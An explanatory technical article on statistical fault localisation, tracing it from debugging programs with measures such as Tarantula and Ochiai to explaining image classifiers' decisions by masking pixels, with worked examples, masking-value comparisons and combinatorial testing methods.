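# Statistical Fault Localisation as a Way of Explaining Neural Network Decisions

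## Finding faults in programs and causes in a network's input

Statistical fault localisation (SFL) uses counts from test runs to find likely bugs in a computer program. An engineer runs the program on a set of tests, records which parts run in each test, and ranks the parts by how strongly their execution is associated with test failure. Many authors call the technique spectrum-based fault localisation, where a spectrum is the record of which parts ran in which test. Since 2019, researchers have used the same counting method to explain the decisions of neural networks, at first those that label images. They repeatedly mask parts of an image, record whether the network still gives its original label each time, and rank the parts by how strongly their presence is associated with that label. The top-ranked parts serve as the explanation because the label appears to depend on them.

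### A thirteen-line program and six tests

Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, work through a thirteen-line program that reads three numbers, x, y and z, and prints the middle one. The program begins by guessing that z is the middle number and then corrects the guess through a series of comparisons. One correction is wrong. Line 7 runs when y is no larger than x and x is smaller than z, so the middle number is x, but the line sets the answer to y. The program gets six tests:

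| Input (x, y, z) | Lines that run | Printed | Correct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5 | 1–4, 6, 7, 13 | 3 | 3 | pass |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1–5, 13 | 2 | 2 | pass |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1–3, 8–10, 13 | 2 | 2 | pass |
| 5, 5, 5 | 1–3, 8, 9, 11, 13 | 5 | 5 | pass |
| 5, 3, 4 | 1–4, 6, 13 | 4 | 4 | pass |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1–4, 6, 7, 13 | 1 | 2 | fail |

For each line, the engineer now needs only four counts: how many failing tests ran it, how many passing tests ran it, how many failing tests did not, and how many passing tests did not. A formula called the suspiciousness measure turns these counts into a score. Jones and Harrold's tool, Tarantula, divides the share of failing tests that ran the line by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that ran it. A line scores 1 if only failing tests run it and 0 if only passing tests do.

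| Line | Ran, test failed | Ran, test passed | Did not run, test failed | Did not run, test passed | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.63 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 13 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 8, 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| 5, 10, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Lines with equal scores all take the rank of the last among them, which is the number of lines an engineer might have to read to reach the end of the tie. The engineer inspects lines in ranked order, and here the top-ranked line is the faulty one.

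The test on 3, 3, 5 runs the faulty line but passes because x and y are equal. Faults often stay hidden in this way. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, give the example of a routine for sorting fractions that swaps the numerators but not the denominators. On the sequence 4/1, 2/2, 0/1, the first swap produces a wrong fraction, but later swaps cancel the mistake and the output is correct. Such passes defeat a simpler technique, which keeps only the lines that the failing test ran and no passing test did. It returns nothing on the six tests above, though it would return exactly line 7 if the test on 3, 3, 5 were left out. Counting works better here because a lucky pass lowers the faulty line's score without removing the line from the list.

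Lines 4 and 6 also rank high, although nothing is wrong with them. The program must run both to reach line 7, so they run in the failing test as well. The score measures association, and the main objection to SFL in *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) is that the engineer wants to know what caused the failure but gets a list of things that correlate with it. According to the paper, this difference matters most when several faults are each enough to produce the failure, when one fault produces it before another can, or when later code hides a fault's effect before it reaches the output.

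### Where the method came from

Test runs were used to find bugs before Tarantula. De Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), in *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, credit the first such technique to Collofello and Cousins, who compared the paths of many passing tests with the path of a single failing one and tried ten scoring formulas. Tarantula began as a visualisation. In *Visually Encoding Program Test Information to Find Faults in Software*, a Georgia Tech technical report, Eagan, Harrold and colleagues (2001) coloured each line of source code according to the tests that ran it: red for mainly failing tests, green for mainly passing ones and yellow for a mixture. Jones, Harrold and Stasko presented the technique again the following year in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*. By 2005 Jones and Harrold had replaced the colour with a numerical score, and their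 ranking located faults better than the four other techniques they compared on a common set of faulty programs.

Ochiai, the other measure that recurs throughout this literature, comes from biology. It is named after the researcher who published a 1957 study of soles and related fish around Japan, and biologists have since used the formula to compare genetic material. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund brought it to debugging in 2006, in *An Evaluation of Similarity Coefficients for Software Fault Localization*. For each block of code, they recorded a column of ones and zeros showing whether the block was active in each run, and they recorded a further column showing whether each run failed. The block whose column most resembles the failure column is the most likely to contain the bug, and Ochiai is one of many existing statistical measures of that resemblance. On the Siemens suite, seven small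 C programs with known faults, Ochiai reduced the code left to inspect by 5% on average against the next best measure and by up to 30% in particular cases. The experiment covered only faults confined to one place in the code, so the margin may not carry over to messier programs.

SFL appealed to engineers because it requires little extra work or computation. It uses records that testing tools already collect, and it needs no formal model of the program, which is very hard to write for real software. Abreu and colleagues found that recording which blocks ran added about 6% to running time. This low overhead comes with lower accuracy. In one of their experiments, an engineer still had to inspect about a fifth of the program on average after the diagnosis.

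De Souza and colleagues found that software companies rarely used SFL. They attributed this partly to evaluations on small programs with a single known fault and partly to a shortage of studies with working developers. SFL may now be used mainly inside other tools. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes it as widely integrated into automatic program repair systems. SFL also now has stronger competition as a standalone debugging method. In *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework* (2025), a method built on the language model GPT-4.1-mini located more faults than Ochiai at every cut-off on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs.

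### Explaining one answer of an image classifier

An image classifier is a function from pixels to a label. Its input might be a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 in all, and its output the word "cat". A neural network computes the label through a chain of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. The coefficients in these layers come from training on labelled examples, not from a programmer. An engineer who suspects a line of an ordinary program can read it and see what is wrong, but reading the network's code does not explain why it answered "cat", because no line deals with ears or whiskers.

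One can still ask which parts of the image the answer depends on. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the explanations SFL provides as local, post hoc and black-box. A local explanation applies to one image, not to every image with the same label. A post hoc explanation deals with a finished model that was not built with explanation in mind. A black-box method feeds inputs to the network and reads the outputs, with no access to the architecture, the coefficients or the gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input or an internal value changes). In the strictest case, the user sees only the top label. Black-box methods suit proprietary systems, for example in healthcare, where outsiders cannot examine the internal layers.

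Researchers regularly compare SFL with four other methods for answering the same question. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which masks random selections of patches and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The model's weight on each patch measures that patch's importance. SHAP treats the parts of the input as players in a cooperative game and estimates each part's Shapley value, which measures its contribution to the output. RISE scores a pixel by the network's average confidence in the label over random masks that leave the pixel visible. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of a label's score at the network's final convolutional layer, which retains a coarse map of the image, and uses it to highlight the regions that matter most to that label.

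Grad-CAM therefore needs access to the network's internals, but only a single backward pass. Like SFL, the other three are perturbation methods in their black-box forms, which means they repeatedly alter the input and observe the output. They work on any classifier, but each explanation requires many network runs.

### From statements to pixels

Youcheng Sun, Hana Chockler, Xiaowei Huang and Daniel Kroening began the work on input features with two papers. The first, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2019), presented a tool named PROTOZOA. The second, *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Statistical Fault Localization* (2020), renamed the tool DeepCover and compared it with a wider range of competing methods.

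The method treats the image as the program, its pixels as the statements, and the network as the machine that runs them. The experimenter runs the network on many copies of one image, each with a different random selection of pixels masked, much as a tester runs one program on many inputs.

| Debugging a program | Explaining a network's answer |
|---|---|
| The program | The input, for instance an image |
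| A statement | A feature: a pixel, a patch or a word |
| The statement runs | The feature stays visible |
| The statement does not run | A masking value, such as black, replaces the feature |
| A test | A masked variant of the input |
| The failure to trace | The original answer to explain |
| A suspicious statement | An important feature |

Sun and colleagues count a variant as passing if the network keeps its original label and as failing if the label changes, though they concede that they are "slightly abusing" the two words. A debugger looks for statements associated with failure, whereas someone explaining a label looks for pixels associated with keeping it, which are found in the passing variants. Suppose the network keeps the label exactly when one particular pixel is visible. With passing and failing in their usual places in the formula, Tarantula gives that pixel a score of 0, the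 lowest possible, although the label depends on it entirely. For the analogy to hold, the formula must treat variants that keep the original label as the failures, whatever they are called.

The two cases do differ in other respects. Debugging presupposes a fault, whereas the counting on images works the same way whether the label is right or wrong. A change of label isn't a malfunction either, since a network should stop outputting "cat" once the cat is hidden. A high "suspiciousness" score therefore marks a pixel as relevant to the label, not as faulty, and a person still has to judge whether the pixel should have been relevant.

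The tests are also made differently. Engineers write a program's tests and need a correct output for each one; the Siemens suite includes a fault-free version of every program for this purpose. For a network, the tests are masked variants of a single image, judged against the network's own answer on the full image. Each test therefore needs one network run and no human labelling, and the experimenter can make as many as computing time allows.

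Masking pixels also avoids a problem that arises with programs. Line 6 of the small program runs whenever line 7 does, so some of the suspicion attached to one also falls on the other. As Chockler and colleagues point out, covering one pixel leaves the values of all the others unchanged, so the experimenter can mask any combination at random. Masking is therefore an intervention, whereas coverage of a program is mostly an observation, so scores from masking are somewhat closer to a causal claim. However, the variants are odd pictures with holes in them, and the ranking they yield holds for one image only.

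The biggest difference is probably that a network's input contains no single faulty line to find. In a debugging benchmark, the bug's location is known, so evaluators can count how far down the ranking it appears. An image usually contains many sets of pixels that would each be enough for the label. In a picture of a cat, the face might be enough, or the striped flank. Sun and colleagues note that the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the size of the image. Navaratnarajah and colleagues list cases with several sufficient causes among the hard ones for debugging, but such cases may well be normal for photographs. A single pixel out of 50,000 will also seldom decide the label alone, so the scores describe regions more than points, and there is no known correct answer against which to check the top-ranked pixel. Researchers who want to find a defect inside a network have to apply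 SFL to its neurons instead, which is closer to the method's original use.

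## Making masked variants of the input

The experimenter must first build a test suite of masked variants of the image. They choose how much of the image each variant hides, whether to hide pixels individually or in blocks, how many variants to make, and what to put over the hidden parts.

### DeepCover's generator

A useful suite contains both outcomes. If every variant keeps the label, hiding a pixel never coincides with a change, and the counts cannot separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. No single amount of masking produces both outcomes for every image, because one label may survive the loss of most of the picture while another changes after a tenth of it has gone. Sun and colleagues therefore adjust the amount as they go. Their generator takes the network, the image, a masking fraction σ, a step ε and a suite size m, and proceeds as follows:

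1. Start with an empty suite.
2. Pick a fraction σ of the image's pixels at random, mask them, and add the result to the suite.
3. Run the network on this variant.
4. If the label changed, lower σ by ε, but not below 0.
5. If the label stayed the same, raise σ by ε, but not above 1.
6. Go back to step 2 until the suite holds m variants.

The published settings are σ = 1/5, ε = 1/6 and m = 2,000. Here are the first seven rounds for an invented image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in all) whose label tends to change once about half the image is hidden:

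| Round | Fraction masked | Pixels masked | Label | Next fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10,035 | kept | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 18,398 | kept | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 26,761 | changed | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 18,398 | kept | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 26,761 | kept | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 35,123 | changed | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 26,761 | changed | 0.37 |

Rounds 3 and 5 mask the same number of pixels but have different outcomes, because each round draws a new set of pixels. Such pairs are the most informative, since they differ only in which pixels they hide.

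The two kinds of label stay balanced because each kept label raises the fraction by 1/6 and each changed label lowers it by 1/6. The fraction starts at 1/5 and must stay between 0 and 1, so as long as it does not reach either limit, kept labels can outnumber changed ones by at most four. The most uneven split in a suite of 2,000 is therefore 1,002 to 998.

The method works less well when the masked fraction reaches 0 or 1. If masking a sixth of the pixels always changes the label, the fraction ends up alternating between 0 and 1/6. Half the suite then consists of unaltered copies of the image, and the other half always loses the label, so the counts give no information about individual pixels. A smaller step would fix this. If the network instead gives a completely masked image the original label, the fraction stays at 1 once it gets there, and the generator fills the rest of the suite with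 identical blank images.

RISE does not need this feedback because it averages the network's confidence, which can change even when the top label does not. DeepCover uses only the label, so it has to search for masked variants near the point where the label changes.

The feedback also raises every pixel's score, because variants with less masking keep the label more often and each pixel is more likely to be visible in them. If the masked fraction alternated between 0.37, where the label survived, and 0.53, where it changed, a pixel with no influence would be visible in 63% of the variants that kept the label and 47% of those that lost it. The increase is the same for all pixels, so it does not change their ranking. However, a positive association alone does not show that a pixel matters, because only its position relative to other pixels is informative.

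### Suite size, noise and patches

Sun and colleagues chose their settings by trial, then tested them by measuring the size of the final explanation, with fewer pixels being better. In 2019 they compared suites of 200 and 2,000 variants on MobileNet, a small image classifier, and the larger suites gave smaller explanations. According to their 2020 paper, using the smaller suite enlarged the explanation by about 3% of the image's pixels. That difference is noticeable, since the explanations covered roughly a tenth of most images, but it is a modest improvement for ten times as many network runs. Those runs take up almost all of the tool's time, so in the 2019 paper they suggested starting with 200 variants and making more only if the explanation looks poor.

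Sun and colleagues also deliberately unbalanced some suites with extra variants that kept the label and others with extra variants that lost it. Explanation sizes barely changed for three of the four suspiciousness measures. The exception was Wong-II, which depends on the mix of outcomes because it subtracts one raw count from another. Exact balance therefore seems to matter little for the other measures, although a suite with almost no variants of one kind would still be poor. They concede that their settings may be overfitted to their experiments.

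With 2,000 variants, an irrelevant pixel can look important by chance. Suppose a pixel has no influence on the label, is visible in 1,000 variants and hidden in the other 1,000, and half of all variants keep the label. The difference between the share of variants that keep the label when the pixel is visible and the share that keep it when the pixel is hidden then has a standard error of √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 0.022. About 2.3% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard errors above their mean. If all 50,176 pixels were irrelevant, about 1,100 of them would therefore appear to raise the chance of keeping the label by 4.5 percentage points or more. With this kind of masking, they would be scattered across the picture.

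Adding variants reduces the error slowly. When half of the variants show the pixel, the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the suite size, so 200 variants give 0.071, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. A pixel that raises the chance of keeping the label by one percentage point would need 40,000 variants to stand two standard errors above the rest. A larger suite lowers this two-standard-error threshold, so more of the relevant pixels exceed it, but about 1,100 irrelevant pixels also exceed it however large the suite is.

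Masking whole patches also helps with this problem. When a variant hides half of the pixels individually, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels loses 128 of its 256 on average, with a standard deviation of only 8, so nearly every variant hides between 44% and 56% of the patch. An eye inside the patch becomes speckled but never disappears, and the variants hardly differ in how much of it they show. Masking whole patches leaves the eye fully visible in about half of the variants and hides it completely in the rest, which gives a much stronger contrast. It also reduces the chances for a false alarm, because the image has 196 such patches, and only four or five irrelevant ones would exceed two standard errors by luck.

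Masking whole patches loses detail because every pixel in a patch gets the same score. A whisker and the wall behind it get the same rank if they fall in the same patch. A regular grid can also split an ear across four patches, so that masking any one of them has little effect while the other three are visible.

DeepCover's published pseudocode masks pixels individually. Such masks create little contrast between areas of the image, so it is surprising that Sun and colleagues report explanations concentrated on one area. The tool may group neighbouring pixels in practice, although the pseudocode includes no such step.

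### What replaces a masked pixel

An image network takes a number at every position, so a masked pixel still needs a value. Sun and colleagues describe their masking value as the background colour. Common choices include black, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the original, and new content from a generative model.

Critics object that the resulting pictures are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on whole photographs was not trained on cats with half their pixels blacked out, so its output for such a picture may reveal little about how it classifies the original. The masking value may also influence the output, since black could suggest night or a penguin's back, and the hard edges of a black patch form a shape. The counts would then measure the effect of adding black as well as removing the cat.

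Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, measured how much the choice matters. Chockler is also one of the authors of DeepCover, so the criticism comes from inside this line of work. The experiments used ReX, a later tool from the same line of work, which repeatedly subdivides the parts of the image that matter instead of drawing pixels at random. With ReX they found minimal sufficient sets: pixels that give the original label when everything else is masked, with no smaller part of the set being enough. They drew 150 images from each of three datasets and filled the masked area with the minimum pixel value, the maximum, the mean or zero. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the sets covered these average shares of the image for three networks:

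| Masking value | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5.8% | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| Maximum | 7.0% | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Mean | 3.5% | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Zero | 2.9% | 9.3% | 1.8% |

Masking with the maximum value instead of zero more than doubled the size of the explanation for ResNet-50 but barely changed it for EfficientNet-V2. Zero is probably a mid-grey here rather than black, because image networks usually receive pixels after subtraction of the training set's mean colour. This would explain why the results for zero resemble those for the mean. A neutral grey may disturb the network less, so that fewer original pixels are needed to restore the label. LIME's explanations also depend on the masking value, and on RegNetY they were four times as large with the maximum value as with zero.

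Explanations of similar size can still contain different pixels. Chanchal and colleagues measured the overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. The score ranged from 0.56 to 0.78 between pairs of masking values, so for two sets of equal size, changing the masking value replaces between 22% and 44% of the explanation.

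For one photograph of an ibex, each of the four masking values led to a set of pixels that EfficientNet-V2 still labelled "ibex", but none of these sets contained any part of the animal. The network may have learned to recognise an ibex by its surroundings, or the mask itself may have contributed to the label. An experiment with a single masking value cannot distinguish between these explanations.

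No masking value was reliably best. Chanchal and colleagues pasted each explanation onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours and recorded how often the label stayed the same. For RegNetY, the minimum and maximum values gave similar results on the two ImageNet datasets, but zero seemed the most suitable on PASCAL VOC, another photograph collection. A default chosen on one dataset may therefore work badly on another.

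One defence is that the network really did produce those outputs. If it labels a set of pixels on a grey background "ibex", that is a fact about the network, and Chanchal and colleagues stress that such a set need not make sense to a person. This defence is fair if the aim is to learn which inputs the network classifies as an ibex, but weaker if the user wants to know why it gave that label to the original photograph, in which no pixels were masked.

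Other methods try to make the masked image more natural. Chanchal and colleagues credit Fong and Vedaldi with introducing blur for this purpose. Blur avoids hard edges, but it leaves colour and coarse shape behind, so a blurred orange patch may still suggest a tiger. Generative models can fill the gap with plausible content, which keeps the whole picture realistic. However, they add a second black box to an experiment meant to explain the first, and a good generative model might restore the very feature that was masked, such as a cat's face.

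Activation-Deactivation needs no masking values because it leaves the photograph intact and hides parts of it inside the network. A convolutional network computes each internal value, or activation, from a small window of values in the layer below. The method carries a map of the hidden positions through the network and calculates what share of each window is visible. If that share is at or below a threshold, the method sets the activation to zero so that hidden content does not reach later layers. When nothing is hidden, the altered network provably gives the same output as the original. An earlier method, LayerMask, lacks this guarantee.

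In most of the tests, explanations made this way kept their label on plain backgrounds more often than those made with any masking value. They also shared few pixels with the others, with Dice scores of at most 0.2 to 0.47. Part of the advantage may come from their size, since a larger piece of the original image should keep its label more easily when the background changes. On ImageNet they covered 7.1% of the image for ResNet-50, 16.3% for EfficientNet-V2 and 7.7% for RegNetY, more than with any masking value in the table. Chanchal and colleagues use the same reasoning to discount a good result for a version of LayerMask whose explanations were very large. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, their own method's success rate fell to about 20% at the strictest confidence threshold.

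The method currently works only for convolutional networks and needs access to their internals, so it gives up the black-box setting. It also leaks where a window covers both hidden and visible pixels, as almost every window does when the mask is made of scattered single pixels, like those in DeepCover's pseudocode. A cruder method that needs only black-box access is to repeat the experiment with two or three masking values and put more trust in the pixels that rank high every time. This takes two or three times as many network runs, but it shows when an explanation depends on the masking colour.

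### Choosing the combinations by design

Random masking is wasteful. When 2,000 variants each hide about half of the pixels, any two pixels occur in each of their four possible states (both visible, both hidden, or one of each) about 500 times. Software testers can get every such combination at least once from far fewer tests by using a covering array. *BayesFLo* (2024) describes this as a design that covers each combination of inputs, up to a chosen size, at least once. For three parts of an image and combinations of two, four variants out of the possible eight are enough:

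| Variant | Ear | Eye | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | visible | visible |
| 2 | visible | masked | masked |
| 3 | masked | visible | masked |
| 4 | masked | masked | visible |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of states. The saving grows quickly with the number of parts, because the smallest array grows only with the logarithm of that number. Twenty parts allow more than a million variants, but twelve variants can cover all the pairs.

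Twelve tests are far too few for the averaging described above, since the standard error would be about 0.29. Covering arrays work by elimination instead. A network without randomness always gives the same label to the same variant. If the label stays the same in one test with the ear and eye both masked, masking that pair is not enough to change it, and the experimenter can rule the pair out.

Elimination seldom isolates the cause, because one changed label leaves many possibilities. A variant made of twenty parts contains 190 pairs of states, 1,140 triples and over a million combinations in all. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes one solution, the locating array, in which every set of a given number of combinations corresponds to a unique set of tests. The pattern of failures then points to the cause without further testing. This suits systems whose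 behaviour varies from run to run, where follow-up tests are hard to interpret. However, such arrays are hard to construct, and the paper presents what are believed to be the first non-trivial ones for two causes at once.

For a network with fixed outputs, follow-up tests are cheap and easy to interpret. Ghandehari, Lei and colleagues, in *A Combinatorial Testing-Based Approach to Fault Localization*, present a method called BEN that uses the first results to choose them. BEN treats a combination as suspicious if it has appeared only in failing tests. It then scores each single state in the suspicious combinations, such as "ear masked", by averaging three shares:

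- the share of failing tests that contain the state
- the share of tests containing the state that fail
- the share of suspicious combinations that include the state.

BEN scores a combination by averaging the scores of its states. It also averages the scores of everything else in the same failing test, which it calls the environment. If there are several failing tests, it uses the lowest of these environment averages. A combination ranks high if its own score is high and its environment's score is low, because the failure is then harder to attribute to anything else.

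An example from the paper can be adapted to an image with four segments, a, b, c and d. Masking all four changes the label, which counts as a failure. Masking only c and d does not, so that pair is ruled out and five suspicious pairs remain. "Segment a masked" appears in the only failing test, in no passing test and in three of the five pairs, so its score is the average of 1, 1 and 3/5, or 0.87. The score for c is the average of 1, 1/2 and 2/5, or 0.63.

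| Segments masked together | Own score | Environment's score |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| a and c, a and d, b and c, or b and d | 0.75 | 0.75 |

BEN tests the top-ranked pair by masking a and b and setting the other segments to their least suspicious state, which here is visible. If the label stays the same, BEN drops the pair. If the label changes, BEN reports the pair as the likely cause, though a user can ask for several such tests before accepting it. When no suspicious pairs remain, BEN moves on to triples.

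The link between this kind of testing and explanation dates from the same time as PROTOZOA. In *An Application of Combinatorial Methods for Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Kuhn and Kacker (2019) argued that explaining a decision is closely related to locating a fault in combinatorial testing. In *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) justified classifications by finding combinations of features that are present in members of a class and absent or rare elsewhere. Their method works on tables of data, not images.

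Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers*, applied BEN to VGG16, an older image classifier. They divided each image into at most 25 segments of similar colour, masked segments in black, and looked for a small group whose removal changes the label. DeepCover instead looks for pixels that are enough to keep the label. BEN succeeded on 44 of 50 images. For 24 of them, masking the combination it reported was enough to change the label, and 22 of those combinations had only one or two segments. The other 20 images needed extra segments masked. In a picture of a tiger, the label changed to "Egyptian cat" only after six segments were masked.

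The search took about 25 network runs per image on average, compared with 1,000 for SHAP in the same paper and 2,000 for DeepCover's standard suite. It needs fewer runs largely because its segments are coarse, averaging about 2,000 pixels each at VGG16's usual input size. The black masking colour also matters. In one image, masking a single segment changed the label from "white stork" to "black stork". The paper counts this as a successful explanation, but the black patch may have produced the new label by making the bird look darker.

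BEN failed on six images. It stopped with an error on one, and on the other five every additional test kept the original label, so it had no failures to analyse. Chandrasekaran and colleagues propose covering larger combinations or using larger segments. A rule like DeepCover's, which hides more of the image each time the label stays the same, might also work.

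## Counting outcomes and scoring each feature

Once the suite exists, the experimenter reduces it to four counts for each feature and puts them into a suspiciousness measure. This step needs no further network runs. The counts record whether the feature was visible and whether the network kept its original label:

- VK: visible, label kept
- HK: hidden, label kept
- VC: visible, label changed
- HC: hidden, label changed

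### Four measures on a four-patch image

In an invented example, an image is cut into four patches, A to D. The network labels the image "dog" exactly when A is visible together with at least one of B and C. D is background and has no influence. Four patches allow only 16 variants, so the experimenter can try them all. The label stays "dog" in six of them, which show AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD, and changes in the other ten.

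| Patch | VK | HK | VC | HC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

DeepCover offers four measures. With "label kept" in the place of "test failed" and "visible" in the place of "executed", they give these scores:

| Measure | Formula | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | VK / √((VK + HK)(VK + VC)) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
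| Tarantula | (VK/(VK + HK)) / (VK/(VK + HK) + VC/(VC + HC)) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Zoltar | VK / (VK + HK + VC + 10,000 × HK × VC / VK) | 0.75 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |
| Wong-II | VK − VC | 4 | 0 | −2 |

All four put A first, B and C level behind it, and D last, which is the right order.

The Ochiai score is the square root of the product of two shares. The first is the share of label-keeping variants that show the patch, which is 6/6 for A. The second is the share of variants showing the patch that keep the label, which is 6/8 for A. A patch scores high only if both shares are high.

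Tarantula gives D a score of 0.5 because D appears in half of the variants that kept the label and half of those that lost it.

Zoltar applies a very large penalty to any patch that is sometimes hidden when the label stays the same (HK above zero) and sometimes visible when the label changes (VC above zero). A avoids the penalty because the network never answers "dog" when A is hidden, so its HK is zero. B and C incur the penalty, and their scores fall almost to zero.

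Wong-II is just a subtraction, but it gives the same ranking as a more intuitive measure, VK + HC, which counts the variants in which the patch's state matches the outcome. Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao prove this in *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis*. The count is 14 of 16 variants for A, 10 for B and C, and 8 for D, which is what chance would give on average.

The scores mean little on their own. D has no influence, yet Ochiai gives it 0.43. An irrelevant patch's Ochiai score depends on how many variants keep the label and how many show the patch, so it changes from one suite to the next. A score of 0.5 might belong to an important patch in one image and to a blank wall in another. Wong-II gives B and C zero, although both matter. Tarantula has a fixed neutral value of 0.5 when all masks are tried, but in practice DeepCover's feedback rule raises the scores of irrelevant pixels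 above it.

### Which outcome counts as the failure

Sun and colleagues call a variant failing if its label changed, and both of their papers count a pixel as executed if it is not masked. If a programmer follows these definitions literally, VC takes the place of VK in every formula and the ranking turns upside down. The Ochiai scores show the effect:

| What counts as failure | What counts as executed | A | B and C | D |
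|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label kept | Visible | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Label changed | Masked | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Label changed (literal definition) | Visible (literal definition) | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The literal definition ranks the background patch first and the indispensable patch last. A tool that revealed patches in this order would have to show all four before the network output "dog". The literal definition also reverses the rankings from the other three measures. Tarantula's literal score is one minus its correct score, and Wong-II's is its correct score with the sign changed.

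Either of the first two conventions fixes the analogy. In the first, the original label is the event to explain and a visible patch is a possible cause. The second keeps the everyday sense of failure, which is losing the label, and treats masking a patch as the equivalent of executing a statement. BEN, the combinatorial method described above, uses the second convention when it looks for masked segments that change the label.

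Tarantula's top score of 1 means something slightly different under each convention. Under the first, a patch scores 1 if the label stays the same whenever the patch is visible, so the patch appears to be enough by itself. Under the second, a patch scores 1 if masking it always changes the label, so the label appears to require it. Patch A is required but not enough alone, and it scores 0.83 under the first convention and 1 under the second.

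The tool presumably counts outcomes correctly, even if the written definitions imply otherwise. For a photograph of a raccoon, Sun and colleagues report that Tarantula ranks the pixels of the animal's head highest. A reversed count would have ranked the least relevant pixels highest. Anyone who reimplements the method from the published definitions should still test it first on an example like the one above.

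### Why the measures mostly agree

All four measures ranked the patches identically because each patch was visible in exactly eight variants. When every feature is visible equally often, these measures always give the same order.

To see why, let K be the number of variants that kept the label and v the number that show a given feature. K is the same for all features by definition, and v is the same by assumption. Write x for VK. Then HK is K − x and VC is v − x, so x alone determines the score:

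- Ochiai becomes x / √(Kv), which rises with x.
- Tarantula ranks features in the same order as VK/VC, as Naish and colleagues prove, and this ratio becomes x/(v − x), which rises with x.
- Wong-II becomes 2x − v, which rises with x.
- Zoltar has x on top, and every part of its denominator that varies shrinks as x grows, so it rises with x too.

A simpler score gives the same order. It is the share of variants that keep the label when the feature is visible, minus the share that keep it when the feature is hidden. The score is 0.75 for A (6/8 − 0/8), 0.25 for B and C (4/8 − 2/8), and 0 for D. Unlike the Ochiai score, it has a plain meaning, which is the average effect of showing the feature.

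When all masks are equally likely, this difference is known in game theory as the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power. It is the average change in the outcome when the feature is added to each combination of the other features. Adding A to the eight combinations of B, C and D changes the answer to "dog" six times, which again gives 0.75. The two calculations agree because each variant that shows A can be paired with one that differs only in hiding A.

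The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, averages the same changes but gives equal total weight to each size of combination, whereas the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each combination. In the example, the Shapley values are 2/3 for A, 1/6 each for B and C, and 0 for D. On a suite of uniformly random masks, SFL and SHAP would therefore differ mainly in how they weight combinations. DeepCover's scores estimate the Banzhaf value only loosely, because its generator keeps adjusting how much it hides and so the masks are not uniformly random.

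The measures can disagree when some features are visible more often than others. Suppose 20 of 100 variants of another image keep the label. A patch with the nose is visible in 10 variants, a patch with the flank in 60, and a patch of wall in 10. A fifth of the variants that show the wall patch keep the label, the same share as in the whole suite, so the wall is irrelevant.

| | Nose | Flank | Wall |
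|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, label kept (VK) | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| Visible, label changed (VC) | 5 | 42 | 8 |
| Ochiai | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Tarantula | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Zoltar | 0.00003 | 0.0004 | 0.000003 |
| Wong-II | 0 | −24 | −6 |
| Difference in rates | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |

Tarantula ranks the nose first because half of the variants that show it keep the label. Ochiai and Zoltar rank the flank first because it is visible in 18 of the 20 variants that keep the label. Both answers are defensible, but Wong-II wrongly ranks the wall above the flank.

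It makes this mistake because it is not normalised. Most of these variants lost the label, so each appearance of a patch is more likely to add to VC than to VK, and a patch that appears often accumulates a large negative score. The wall scores higher only because the experimenter rarely showed it. If most variants had kept the label, the patches visible most often would have scored too high instead.

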